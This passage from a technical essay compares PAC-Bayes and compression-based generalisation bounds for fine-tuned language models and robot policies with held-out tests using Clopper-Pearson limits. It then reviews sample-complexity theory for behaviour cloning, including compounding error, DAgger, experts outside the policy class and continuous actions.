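| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| SQL | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

These penalties match the paper's main result, that the guarantees lie within 6 to 11 points of the student's accuracy, but they fit its breakdown of the penalties less well. Zhu and colleagues attribute 7 to 8 points to the limited number of prompts in each of the first three domains. With about 450,000 prompts, penalties of that size imply an adapter of roughly 6,300 to 8,300 bits. The mathematics adapter is in that range, but the programming and general-knowledge adapters are much smaller because over 80% of their numbers round to the same level near zero. For each of these two, the formula gives a penalty of only about 5 points for the limited number of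 prompts. The paper's breakdown may group the terms differently.

An ordinary adapter is too large to give a useful bound, even when compressed. With the mathematics prompts, the penalty reaches 100 points at about a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, and beyond that even a perfect score on the training prompts guarantees nothing. The teachers' compressed adapters take on average 14,796 times as many bits as the students', or around 85 million bits, which would give a penalty of about 900 points. Zhu and colleagues found that even the smallest standard LoRA adapter on this model gives a vacuous bound at every level of rounding they tried.

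### What the guarantees are worth

All four guarantees exceed the base model's measured accuracy, by between 9 and 51 points. The largest margin is on SQL, where the base model got about 5% right. SQL answers had to appear between specified tags, so part of the improvement may come from learning the format.

The models with the guarantee are also less accurate. The students keep 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy, and outside SQL the compression loses 6 to 11 points. A company that wanted the best model would deploy the teacher, which has no guarantee.

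Much of the bounds' tightness comes from prompts that could equally have been used as a test set. The final teacher and student runs each took 200 steps with 64 prompts per step, so together they used at most 25,600 of the 456,285 prompts in the mathematics set, or less than 6%. The theorem allows $m$ to count all the prompts in the set, regardless of which ones influenced the adapter. If the set had contained only the 25,600 prompts that training could have used, the penalty would have been about 39 points.

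The theorem also assumes that the decoder, which includes the base model, doesn't depend on the prompts. This assumption fails if the base model was pretrained on the same questions, which is a real possibility for public question sets.

Zhu and colleagues' rewards come from a checker rather than from demonstrations or preferences, but the result still matters for both because the proof doesn't depend on the source of the reward. It requires a score within fixed limits for each response and a short description of what training changed. If people rated the responses, the theorem would guarantee an average rating on new prompts from the same source. If a learned reward model scored them, the guarantee would apply to that model's scores, including any mistaken ones.

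Using human ratings would make the calculation more expensive, but still possible. Sixty-four responses to each of 4,096 prompts would require about 262,000 ratings. Using one response per prompt would reduce that to 4,096, but the penalty in mathematics would rise from 10.9 to about 18 points.

### Policies trained on preferences

Nobody appears to have published a computed bound of this kind for a policy trained on human preferences, though there are theorems. *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (2024) analyses how the reward implied by a DPO-trained policy changes during training and bounds how often the policy will misjudge which of two new responses people prefer. *VRM* (2026) gives a PAC-Bayes bound on the same kind of error for a reward model that uses hidden variables. Computing that bound would require a KL term that covers everything training fitted to the comparisons. Ren and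 colleagues could restrict their KL term to a short hidden vector only because they had frozen the rest of the network before drawing the data used for certification.

The closest example to a certified reward model is a safety judge, a language model that classifies another model's responses as acceptable or not. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, fine-tuned five such judges on four data sets of safety labels. They obtained non-vacuous and often tight guarantees, using the same data for training and certification.

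At this scale, minor details of storage affect the bound. One of Lamb and colleagues' adapters for an 8-billion-parameter judge has a single trainable number in each of 32 layers. At two bits each, these numbers take 64 bits, but the 16-bit scale factors needed to decode them, one per layer, take another 512. Lamb and colleagues let all the layers share one scale factor, which reduces the total from 576 bits to 80. If the judge misclassified 10% of 10,000 training examples, this change would lower their bound on its error rate from about 21% to about 14% at $\delta=0.05$.

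Lamb and colleagues also found that the tightness of the guarantee depends more on the size of the adaptation than on the size of the underlying model. This is encouraging for reward models, which are often adaptations of large models too. But the guarantee assumes that the judge classifies responses from a fixed model. RLHF breaks this assumption because it changes the policy to raise the reward model's score.

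Labiad, Videau and colleagues (2025), in *Tuning without Peeking*, come closer to certifying a preference-trained policy itself. Their method proposes a random change to a language model, compares the changed model with the best one so far on a whole data set, and keeps only the verdict. After $b$ such comparisons, the final model depends on the data only through $b$ yes-or-no answers, so at most $2^b$ final models are possible for a given random seed. The union bound then gives a gap of at most

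$$\sqrt{\frac{(b+1)\log2+\log(1/\delta)}{2s}}$$

for $s$ independent cases. With 300 comparisons, 10,000 cases and $\delta=0.05$, this is 10.3 points, even if each change alters billions of weights. Compression here applies to the route that training took instead of to the adapter at the end.

Labiad and colleagues' theory covers the case where the verdicts come from users voting between two versions of a chatbot. Each vote would influence the model only through the majority's choice. Their experiments, however, use mathematics problems with known answers and are limited to a few hundred model evaluations.

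## When is a bound better than a held-out test?

The guarantees in the previous section were computed from data that had helped to shape the policy, so each included a penalty for what the policy might have learned from that data. A simpler method is to run the finished policy on fresh cases, count the failures and compute a confidence limit on the failure rate. Because the policy is fixed before the cases are drawn, the limit needs no prior, no compression and no complexity term, and it works as well for a huge network as for a rule with two parameters.

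Where fresh cases are easy to get, a held-out test nearly always gives a stronger guarantee than a bound computed from the training data. Defenders of such bounds are partly right that they avoid the need to hold out data, can serve as training objectives, remain valid when many candidates are compared and may explain why a method generalises. But none of these points makes the bound a better guarantee when a proper test is feasible.

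### Counting failures

Suppose a policy fails $k$ times in $n$ independent trials. The Clopper-Pearson method goes through every possible failure rate $p$ and asks how often a policy with that rate would fail $k$ times or fewer. If the answer is below $\delta$, it rules $p$ out. The upper limit is the largest rate that remains:

$$\bar p=\sup\Big\{p:\ \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}\ge\delta\Big\}.$$

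This limit is below the true rate only if the count is low enough to rule out the true rate, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. For 100 failures in 1,000 trials and $\delta=0.05$, the limit is 11.7%, compared with 13.9% from the Hoeffding formula at the start. Hoeffding's is higher because it allows for the worst possible variance, while Clopper-Pearson uses exact binomial probabilities. A two-sided interval gives each side half of $\delta$, so its upper limit is slightly higher.

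### Two published guarantees, recomputed

Ren and colleagues guaranteed with 99% confidence that their mug-grasping policy would succeed at least 93.0% of the time, and then measured 492 successes in 500 further environments (98.4%). Applying Clopper-Pearson to those 500 trials gives a guarantee of 96.5% at the same confidence, which halves the limit on the failure rate from 7.0% to 3.5%.

Only about 1 point of this difference comes from the KL divergence, the penalty for learning from the data. The $\log(2\sqrt n)$ term adds another 1.1 points, and replacing the exact binomial sum with a binary KL adds 0.5. The remaining point, roughly, allows for error in estimating the training cost from sampled policies. The earlier caveat about the small number of mug shapes applies to both guarantees.

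The language-model comparison is more lopsided. Zhu and colleagues have guarantees 6 to 11 points below the measured accuracy. If they had kept 4,096 prompts out of training, Hoeffding's inequality at $\delta=0.05$ would have cost

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log 20}{2\times4096}}\approx0.019,$$

or 1.9 points. Their own formula spends 2.2 points merely on estimating the training reward from 4,096 prompts, before it adds anything for compression.

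A held-out test could also certify the teacher, whose adapter is much too large for a useful compression bound. Outside SQL, the teacher's guarantee would then be more than ten points higher than the student's, because the teacher is more accurate and the penalty is smaller.

Zhu and colleagues also prove a test-set bound for prompts from a different distribution. Its formula doesn't include the adapter's size because those prompts weren't used to choose the adapter. They used the bound to test each student on the other three domains. All twelve bounds were non-vacuous, and nine improved on the base model.

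### When data are scarce

The mug comparison is unfair in one respect, since the test used 500 environments that the PAC-Bayes guarantee didn't need. If Ren and colleagues had instead held back 125 of their 500 fine-tuning environments, they would have seen two failures at the same failure rate, and Clopper-Pearson would have guaranteed a success rate of at least 93.4%, about the same as PAC-Bayes. A third failure would have lowered this to 92.2%. The policy would have had only 375 environments to learn from, but that probably matters little here, since going from 500 environments to 1,000 in their pushing tasks raised success by less than a percentage point.

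The loss is serious with very small samples. In *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021) studied artificial classification problems with as few as 30 examples. For each kind of bound, they trained a learning algorithm on 80,000 such problems to make the bound as small as possible on average. This shows what each bound could achieve under ideal conditions that no robotics team will have.

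The tightest guarantees came from using 40% of the examples to choose the classifier and applying Clopper-Pearson to the rest. PAC-Bayes came second, slightly ahead of a looser test-set bound based on the binary KL. However, the classifier chosen with 40% of the examples had roughly twice the true error rate of the PAC-Bayes classifier, which had learned from all of them. So the argument about sparing data is right that the policy improves, but wrong that the guarantee does too. Testing first and then retraining on all the examples doesn't provide both, because the test result doesn't apply to the retrained policy.

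Foong and colleagues also show that part of the disadvantage comes from the standard proof. Replacing the binary KL in that proof with any other convex function never gives a bound that is tighter, on average, than the binary-KL bound without its $\log(2\sqrt n)$ term. Even if the learner returns its prior unchanged, that expression only matches the looser test-set bound.

### Training against the bound

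A PAC-Bayes bound holds for every posterior at once, so it stays valid for a posterior chosen by minimising it, whereas data used in training can no longer serve as a held-out test set.

This is a good reason to train with the bound, and the KL penalty also raised the success rate in Majumdar and colleagues' grasping experiment. But an engineer who trains this way can still run a held-out test at the end. The 96.5% above is for a policy that Ren and colleagues trained by minimising a PAC-Bayes bound.

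### Reusing a test set

Researchers often test several checkpoints and report the best. If ten checkpoints all have a true success rate of 70% and each gets 50 trials, the best will score about 80% on average. Some papers now warn about this. *Skill-Adaptive Noise Scheduling for Diffusion Policies* (2026) notes that the original paper on the MimicGen benchmark reported the best checkpoint over 50 episodes, and instead evaluates only the final model, over 500 episodes. *WireCraft* (2026), a simulation benchmark for handling cables, calls its own figures optimistic because it selects checkpoints on its evaluation rollouts.

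*Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse* (2026) selected a checkpoint on one set of layouts and tested it on another. The checkpoint succeeded in 24 of 36 trials on the selection layouts and in 18 of 36 on the new ones. Selection explains only part of the drop, because the training data included rollouts recorded on the selection layouts.

The union bound corrects for selection among $M$ candidates by using $\delta/M$ in place of $\delta$ in Clopper-Pearson, which loosens the guarantee only modestly. With 8 failures in 500 trials, the success rate guaranteed at 99% confidence falls from 96.5% for one candidate to 95.8% for the best of ten and 94.5% for the best of a thousand, which is still above the PAC-Bayes figure. Training-data bounds include a similar correction. For example, Zhu and colleagues add 4 bits for choosing the number of rounding levels.

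Reusing test cases is harder to account for when each result influences the next design. If developers learn only whether a new version beat the old one, the counting argument of Labiad and colleagues applies. Ten tests can lead to at most 1,024 final policies, and the guarantee is again about 94.5%. But if the developers watch videos of the failures and redesign the gripper, nobody can list the policies they might have produced. They then need either new test cases or a bound that covers every policy they could have chosen. PAC-Bayes can provide such a bound, which is a real advantage provided that the final policy is still close to the prior.

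### How many rollouts a robot claim needs

A useful test of a robot policy has to consist of rollouts, which take a lot of time and effort. Prediction error on held-out demonstrations is much easier to measure but can mislead. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) compared four imitation-learning models on a low-cost arm. Held-out error and success both improved with more training data, but they were uncorrelated among checkpoints trained on the same episodes. As *RACE* (2026) points out, held-out evaluation tests the policy only on states along the expert's path, whatever the policy predicts.

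*How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) applies binomial confidence limits to rollouts of cloned policies. It also slightly tightens the Clopper-Pearson limit, whose actual confidence is usually higher than stated because successes are counted in whole numbers. Adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the count makes the confidence exact, but two people with identical results may then report slightly different limits.

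In one experiment, a robot learned to pour ice from a red cup with nothing else on the table, and was then tested with other objects present. It succeeded in 4 of 50 trials when another object was red, and in 38 of 50 when none was. The 95% lower confidence limits on its success rate are 3.5% and 64.1%. A test covers whatever setting it is run in, but a bound computed from the training data would cover neither of these settings, because the table held no other objects during training.

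The limits require that trials be independent, that conditions stay constant, and that the number of trials be fixed in advance. Vincent and colleagues note that running trials until the results look good violates these requirements, as does letting the light change at sunset. To compare two policies at 95% confidence, they compute a 97.5% limit for each and check that the limits don't overlap.

Most robot experiments are too small for such claims. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reviewed 113 papers on methods for robot hands. Of the 89 that used a real robot, 19 did not report the number of trials, and the most common number per condition was ten. Even ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate of 72%, according to the approximate Wilson intervals in *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), or 69% using Clopper-Pearson. With 20 successes in 20 trials, the two-sided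 lower limit on the success rate is 83.2% (*Physical AI*).

Comparisons need still more trials, since both policies' results are noisy. In an example from *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), one policy succeeded 15 times out of 18 and another 11 times out of 17. There was still an 11% chance that the second was better. *PhAIL* (2026), a real-robot benchmark, and the two surveys work out how many rollouts various claims require:

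| Claim | Rollouts needed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One success rate, to within 10 points | about 100 | *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* |
| One success rate, to within 5 points | about 380 | *PhAIL* |
| A 20-point difference, same starting conditions | 57 pairs | *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* |
| 60% against 70%, separate trials | 356 per policy | *Physical AI* |
| A 5-point difference, same starting conditions | 600 to 1,500 pairs | *PhAIL* |

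The figure of 57 assumes that the two policies get different results on 30% of the pairs, which is a guess.

Sequential tests reduce the number of trials needed by letting the evaluator stop early. With an ordinary test, adding trials after an inconclusive result invalidates the stated confidence, as Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) explain in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* Their sequential test for success-or-failure results needs up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods.

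*Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) presents a later method that also accepts partial credit. It starts with a score of 1 and, after each pair of trials, multiplies it by $1+\xi(r_{\text{new}}-r_{\text{old}})$, where $r$ is each policy's progress on the task, from 0 to 1, and $\xi$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on earlier trials. If the new policy is no better than the old, the expected score never rises, so the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The evaluator can therefore check the score after every pair and stop when it reaches 20. With $\xi$ held at 0.5, eight pairs in which only the new policy succeeds would be enough. On existing robot data, the method needed up to 70% fewer rollouts than fixed-size tests.

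### Can a bound explain what a test measures?

A held-out test certifies the performance of one set of weights. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) ran 50 real rollouts per task, policy and condition, far more than usual. Its intervals don't account for variation between training runs, so they don't establish that training again with the same method would produce an equally good policy. Testing several independently trained policies would measure this variation, but it would take several times as much training and testing.

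A theorem about a training procedure could in principle explain generalisation better than a held-out test. The bound for the Gibbs posterior, for example, limits the average gap for any data distribution. The computed certificates explain less. Zhu and colleagues' mathematics teacher generalised well, since its measured accuracy came almost entirely from prompts it had never seen, yet its own compression bound is vacuous. The student shows that a highly compressible policy of similar accuracy exists, but not that the teacher generalised because it was compressible. A more convincing explanation would predict which of several methods has the smallest gap. Kawaguchi and colleagues ran this kind of test.

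### Rare failures

Suppose a policy never fails in $N$ trials. The Clopper-Pearson limit then solves $(1-p)^N=\delta$, which gives

$$\bar p=1-\delta^{1/N}\approx\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{N}.$$

After $N$ trials without a failure, the failure rate can still be as high as about $3/N$ at 95% confidence. This is called the "rule of three", because $\log 20$ is about 3. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the rate could still be one in a thousand, so a fleet of robots that performs 100,000 tasks a day could fail 100 times a day.

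Lowering the limit to one in a million takes three million trials without a failure. At a minute per trial, one robot would have to run continuously for nearly six years. A language model can write three million responses much faster, but a person or a program has to judge them, and the limit covers only the failures that the judge detects.

PAC-Bayes does not help here. With 3,000 training cases, no failures and a KL of zero, it limits the failure rate to 0.26%, compared with 0.10% from the test. No formula can do much better from the same information. A policy that fails once in $N$ trials on average has a 37% chance of passing $N$ trials without a failure, so results like these cannot distinguish it from a policy that never fails.

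Scoring failures by severity doesn't solve the problem either. If a dropped mug scores 0.01 and an injured person scores 1, an average severity of 0.001 per attempt could mean one dropped mug in every ten attempts or one injury in every thousand. Testing deliberately on dangerous cases finds failures sooner, but estimating the failure rate in ordinary use from those tests requires knowing how often such cases arise.

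## How many demonstrations does behaviour cloning need?

Someone about to record demonstrations has no finished policy to run a held-out test on and no rollouts of candidate policies to compute an environment-level certificate from, so they have to estimate from theory how many demonstrations will be enough. Foster and colleagues showed that the number needed to come within a given fraction of the expert's reward depends on the logarithm of the number of candidate policies and need not depend on the horizon. Earlier theory had suggested that the number grows with the square of the horizon, which was too pessimistic for long tasks.

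This result requires the expert's policy to be among the candidate policies and the set of actions to be effectively finite. The error can grow linearly with the horizon if the expert's policy is not a candidate, and exponentially if actions are continuous.

### One mistake and everything after it

Suppose a task has $H$ decisions worth one point each. A cloned policy departs from the expert with probability $\varepsilon$ at each decision, and after its first departure it is in situations that no demonstration covers and earns nothing more. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, add up the damage. The first mistake comes at decision $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$ and forfeits the remaining $H-t+1$ points, so the expected loss is

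$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(H-t+1)\le\min\{H,\varepsilon H^2\}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1\%$, the loss is 4.9 points for 100 decisions and 18.8 points for 200. Doubling the horizon nearly quadruples the loss, an effect called compounding error, because the policy has twice as many chances to make a mistake and each mistake loses about twice as many points on average. If the policy could recover from each mistake after losing one point, the losses would be only 0.1 and 0.2 points.

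Ross and Bagnell proved a bound of this kind for behaviour cloning in 2010 and used a three-state example to show that it can be tight. The states are like a fork, a right road and a wrong road. The expert passes the fork once and then spends 99 decisions on the right road. A learner that turns the wrong way in 10% of episodes, and otherwise copies the expert, has an error rate of $\varepsilon = 0.1\%$ over the expert's $H = 100$ decisions. But it loses all 100 points in those episodes, so its average loss is 10 points, which is exactly $\varepsilon H^2$.

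This shows that a policy with a low error rate can still have a high loss, but not that achieving a low loss requires many demonstrations. A single recording of the expert at the fork would show the learner which way to turn. Rajaraman and colleagues make the same point about Ross and Bagnell's own example, which behaviour cloning solves from one demonstration.

### Asking the expert again

The best-known remedy is DAgger, which Ross and co-workers published in 2011. Over repeated rounds, the expert labels the states that the learner reaches, so the training data also include states that follow the learner's mistakes.

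How much this helps depends on how forgiving the task is. Let $\mu$ be the most expected reward that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. For a car that drifts within its lane, $\mu$ might be one point, whereas beside a cliff it is everything that remains. For a class $\Pi$ of candidate policies, $n$ episodes and a total reward between 0 and $R$, Foster and colleagues compare the two guarantees for a deterministic expert, one that always takes the same action in the same state. Up to constants, they are

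$$\text{cloning: } RH\,\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n},\qquad\text{DAgger: } \mu H\,\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}.$$

With one point per decision, $R=H$ and the first bound is quadratic in the horizon. The second is linear if $\mu$ stays constant.

In the worst case, however, even DAgger's loss grows as $H^2$. Rajaraman and colleagues study tasks with a finite set of states $\mathcal S$, in which the expert may follow a different rule at every step. They prove that behaviour cloning from $N$ demonstrations of a deterministic expert loses at most about $|\mathcal S|H^2/N$ points. They also prove that no learner can do better on every such task, even if it can query the expert throughout $N$ episodes of its own. The learner has to guess what the expert would do in any state that never came up in those episodes, and in their worst-case task it cannot recover from a wrong guess.

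Knowing how the environment responds to actions, for example from an accurate simulator, does help. Rajaraman and colleagues' algorithm for this setting copies the expert in every state in the demonstrations. In other states, it chooses actions that make the distribution of visited states resemble the expert's. Its loss is at most about $|\mathcal S|H^{3/2}/N$. With 50 states and a horizon of 100, limiting the loss to 10 points would take around 5,000 demonstrations, compared with 50,000 for cloning, again up to constants.

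### Counting episodes instead of decisions

Foster and colleagues' improvement comes from analysing whole episodes. A policy $\pi$ gives an episode $\tau$ the probability

$$\mathbb P^{\pi}(\tau)=P_0(x_1)\prod_{h=1}^{H}\pi(a_h\mid x_h)\,P(x_{h+1}\mid x_h,a_h).$$

The environment's factors $P_0$ and $P$ are the same for every policy, so minimising the log loss selects the policy that makes the recorded episodes most probable. This is maximum likelihood estimation over distributions of episodes.

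Now take a candidate whose distribution over episodes is at squared Hellinger distance $D^2$ from the expert's. For one episode drawn from the expert, the average square root of the likelihood ratio is

$$\mathbb E\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb P^{\pi}(\tau)}{\mathbb P^{\pi^*}(\tau)}}=\sum_\tau\sqrt{\mathbb P^{\pi}(\tau)\,\mathbb P^{\pi^*}(\tau)}=1-\frac{D^2}{2}.$$

For $n$ independent demonstrations, the average of the product is $(1-D^2/2)^n\le e^{-nD^2/2}$. The learner can prefer this candidate to the expert's own policy only if the product is at least 1, and by Markov's inequality the chance of that is at most $e^{-nD^2/2}$. A union bound over the class then gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

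$$D^2\le\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The log loss is unbounded, so most of the PAC-Bayes formulas above don't apply to it. This isn't a problem here, because the proof only uses the average of a square root, and that average never exceeds 1.

The remaining step is to bound the lost reward in terms of the distance. For a deterministic expert, let $\rho$ be the probability that the cloned policy departs from the expert at least once in an episode. Suppose both policies face the same random events. They visit the same states until the first departure, so $\rho$ is the same whether we follow the learner or the expert. This avoids the usual difficulty that the two visit different states. The learner earns the same reward as the expert in an episode without a departure, and at most $R$ less in any other. The regret is therefore at most $R\rho$.

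A departure has probability 0 under the expert and $\rho$ under the learner. The squared Hellinger distance between those two yes-or-no distributions is $2-2\sqrt{1-\rho}$, which is at least $\rho$. Discarding the other details of an episode cannot increase the distance, so $\rho\le D^2$ and

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le R\,D^2\le\frac{2R\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Foster and colleagues use a slightly longer derivation and state the result as $8R\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)/n$. *Learning When to Stop* notes that no algorithm can achieve a better rate, even if it can query the expert.

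### A horizon of 100 and 10,000 demonstrations

Take $R=H=100$, $\log|\Pi|=1000$ and $n=10{,}000$. The choice of $\delta$ hardly matters here, since $\delta=0.05$ adds only 3 to the 1,000.

| Bound | Largest possible loss, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Classical, up to constants | 1,000 |
| DAgger with $\mu=1$, up to constants | 10 |
| Foster and colleagues, published constant | 80 |
| The same argument with the constant 2 | 20 |
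| Deterministic candidates only | 10 |

The classical bound is vacuous and would need about a million demonstrations to fall to 10 points. The new rate, $R\log|\Pi|/n$, already gives 10 points, but the guarantee is useful only if the constant in front of it is small.

The last row follows from an even simpler argument. A deterministic candidate that departs from the expert in a fraction $\rho$ of episodes matches all $n$ demonstrations with probability $(1-\rho)^n\le e^{-n\rho}$, so a union bound gives $\rho\le\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$. The old and new analyses both give a bound of 0.1, but the old one bounds the share of decisions that are wrong, which allows ten mistakes per episode, while the new one bounds the share of episodes that contain any mistake.

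This argument doesn't use the log loss, and Foster and colleagues prove a similar result for a learner that counts mismatched actions. They argue that the log loss has an advantage when training stops short of the minimum. An excess loss of $\varepsilon$ then adds a penalty of about $R\varepsilon$ with the log loss but $RH\varepsilon$ with mismatches. However, they sum the log loss over an episode and average the mismatches over its decisions. If both are summed over the episode, the two penalties have the same form. The stronger reasons to use the log loss are practical, since ordinary training can minimise it and it works for experts who randomise their actions.

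### What parameter sharing contributes

The bound has no explicit $H$, but $\log|\Pi|$ may depend on it. Consider 50 states and four actions. If the policy uses one rule throughout the episode, there are $4^{50}$ candidates and $\log|\Pi|\approx69$. If it has a separate rule for each of 100 steps, $\log|\Pi|\approx6{,}931$. By the bound for deterministic candidates, about 720 demonstrations are enough to keep the loss to at most 10% of the total reward in the first case, and about 69,000 in the second. Rajaraman and colleagues study policies with a separate rule for each step, so their quadratic lower bound doesn't contradict the new result.

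Most neural policies reuse the same weights at every step, as a transformer does for every token. For such policies, Foster and colleagues prove that querying the expert cannot improve the rate in general. Their counterexample has only two states, two actions and two candidate policies, and the expert can recover from any mistake in it with little loss of reward.

DAgger can still help on particular tasks. In one of Foster and colleagues' constructions, the expert's first action follows a very complicated random pattern, but any mistake is easy to correct at the second step. A learner that can query the expert ignores the pattern and learns the correction, but one that has only recordings and must return a policy from the class has to learn the pattern. In another construction, a state that the expert never visits reveals which policy is correct. A learner that explores deliberately finds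 this state, while DAgger doesn't.

The horizon can still matter when a policy shares weights across time steps. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) studies language models that learn to operate a computer's command line from expert recordings. Longer recordings contain more varied histories, and two policies that behave identically for 20 commands may differ at the 21st. The number of policies to distinguish using the data therefore grows with the length of the recordings, even though the network stays the same size. Training on shorter prefixes reduces this number but provides no data on the end of the task. The paper derives conditions under which an intermediate length minimises an approximation to its bound. Since more data reduce only the estimation error, one would expect the best length to increase with the number of recordings.

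For large networks, the number of candidate policies is a more serious obstacle than the horizon. The small network with a million 32-bit parameters has $\log|\Pi|\approx22$ million, so the bound with constant 2 requires about 440 million demonstrations to guarantee a loss of at most 10%. Restricting the search to policies that 3,000 bits can describe would reduce this to around 42,000, but such a small class is much less likely to contain the expert's policy.

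### Experts who act at random

Human demonstrators rarely do the same thing twice. For a random expert, Foster and colleagues' bound becomes, up to constants,

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}+R\log n\cdot\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

$\sigma^2$ is the variance in expected reward caused by the expert's own choices, summed over the episode. If an expert passes an obstacle on the left or the right at random and both routes are equally good, that choice adds nothing to $\sigma^2$. If the expert makes one 50/50 choice that decides whether the episode earns 100 points or none, $\sigma$ is 50. In the example above, the square-root term is then about 16 points. Reducing that term to a quarter takes sixteen times as many demonstrations, whereas reducing the bound for a deterministic expert to a quarter takes only four times as many.

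This slower rate is unavoidable in general. Foster and colleagues show that with three states, two actions and two candidate policies, any learner loses on the order of $\sigma/\sqrt n$ with probability at least 1/8, even if it can query the expert. Rajaraman and colleagues had obtained a $1/N$ rate for random experts, but only for the average loss in small, finite tasks. Foster and colleagues think even the average loss is unlikely to shrink that fast for general policy classes.

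### Two flat curves and a rising one

Foster and colleagues tested the effect of the horizon by training networks to imitate other networks. The learner had the same architecture as the expert, which guarantees that the class contains the expert's policy, and they scaled rewards so that the expert always averaged about 1. Two of the tasks, making a simulated two-legged figure walk (Walker2d) and playing an Atari shooting game (Beamrider), do not become harder as they get longer. As the horizon increased from 50 to 500 decisions, the regret for a given number of demonstrations stayed roughly constant in Walker2d and fell slightly in Beamrider. The fall may be due to the extra data, since each longer episode provides ten times as many examples.

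In a text task where a small transformer had to close a sequence of open brackets in the right order, regret increased with the horizon. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task itself, because longer sequences need a more complex policy and so a larger policy class. As evidence, they show that the product of the norms of the expert network's weight matrices also grows with length. Both effects were milder in a driving game.

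The explanation is plausible, but that product is only a rough measure of complexity. The explanation also makes the theory hard to refute, because one can attribute a flat curve to horizon independence and a rising one to complexity. Walker2d and Beamrider are more informative tests because they used the same expert at every horizon.

### An expert outside the class

Foster and colleagues chose their networks so that the class contained the expert, which nobody can do for a human demonstrator or for the text of the internet. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study the case where no candidate matches the expert exactly. Ideally, the learner's squared Hellinger distance from the expert would be at most a small multiple of the best candidate's, plus an error that vanishes with more data. They show that for training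 on the log loss, this multiple can grow in proportion to the horizon, and can be infinite if the candidates' probabilities have no lower limit.

For example, suppose an expert writes one fixed 500-token answer to each prompt, and we compare two candidate policies. Policy A copies the expert perfectly on 99.9% of prompts, but on the rest it gives each of the expert's tokens a probability of 1%. Policy B gives the expert's full answer a probability of 37% on every prompt.

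B's log loss is 1 nat per prompt. A's is zero on most prompts and about 2,300 nats on the rare ones, for an average of 2.3. Minimising log loss therefore selects B, which departs from the expert 63% of the time, over A, which departs 0.1% of the time. More demonstrations make this mistake more likely. If answers were 100 tokens long, A's average loss would be 0.46 nats, and minimising log loss would select A.

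Rohatgi and colleagues note that better training could avoid this in principle, because a known statistical estimator keeps the multiple constant, but the estimator requires a min-max optimisation that is impractical for large models. They also modify the log loss so that the multiple is never much more than $H$, provided that the learner has access to the expert's probabilities and not just its choices. These probabilities are available when a small language model learns from a larger one, but not when it learns from people.

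No objective that sums a separate loss for each token can do fundamentally better than a multiple of order $H$. For a simple class of language models, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can achieve a multiple that grows more slowly than every power of $H$. This does not rule out an efficient algorithm that achieves a smaller power, such as $\sqrt H$.

The amplification disappears if some policy in the class is close to the expert in a stronger sense. Foster and colleagues' bound extends to experts outside the class, with an added term that depends on the chi-squared divergence of the expert's episodes from the best candidate's. This divergence is very large for policy A, because A gives the expert's answers on the rare prompts almost no probability. A candidate that gives reasonable probability to every answer the expert might give is therefore safer than one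 that is usually perfect but occasionally puts almost all its probability on a wrong answer.

An expert who sees more than the learner is always outside the learner's policy class. For example, a demonstrator might hear over the radio which of two identical doors is unlocked and always open that one. The best prediction from the camera images alone is 50-50, so the cloned policy pushes the locked door half the time, however many demonstrations it has. No recording shows what to do after that, because the expert never pushed a locked door. A policy that tried one door and then the other would succeed, but it would not be imitating this expert. Blindfolded experts, who don't get the extra information, do demonstrate this kind of search.

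### When actions are continuous

A robot arm's actions, such as joint angles or forces, are continuous. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, point out that a learner then cannot expect to match the expert exactly. From $n$ noiseless examples, it can estimate a smooth function of one variable to within about $1/n$, but it will almost never get the value exactly right. By the measure used above, it departs from the expert in every episode, so $\rho=1$ and the bound is vacuous.

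This applies to Foster and colleagues' Walker2d experiment. The expert was deterministic, while the learner's actions followed a Gaussian distribution, which gives any single action probability zero. The squared Hellinger distance is therefore at its maximum of 2, so the theorem doesn't explain the experiment's flat curve, although the curve is a real finding.

With continuous actions, what matters is whether small errors stay small, which depends on the physics. Control theorists call a system exponentially incrementally stable if the difference between two runs satisfies

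$$\|x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\|\le C\rho^{t}\|x_1-x'_1\|+\sum_{k=1}^{t}C\rho^{t-k}\|u_k-u'_k\|,$$

where $x$ is the state, $u$ the action, $C\ge1$, and $\rho$ is now a number below 1 that sets how fast a disturbance fades. With $C=1$ and $\rho=0.9$, an error of 0.01 in every action never moves the state by more than 0.1, however long the episode.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that imitation can be hard even when the system is stable both on its own and under the expert's control. In the tasks they construct, any learner restricted to smooth policies without memory, whose randomness doesn't depend on the state, can have an error on deployment of order $1.05^H$ times the achievable error on the expert's data, up to a fixed cap. This factor is about 130 for $H = 100$ decisions and 17,000 for $H = 200$.

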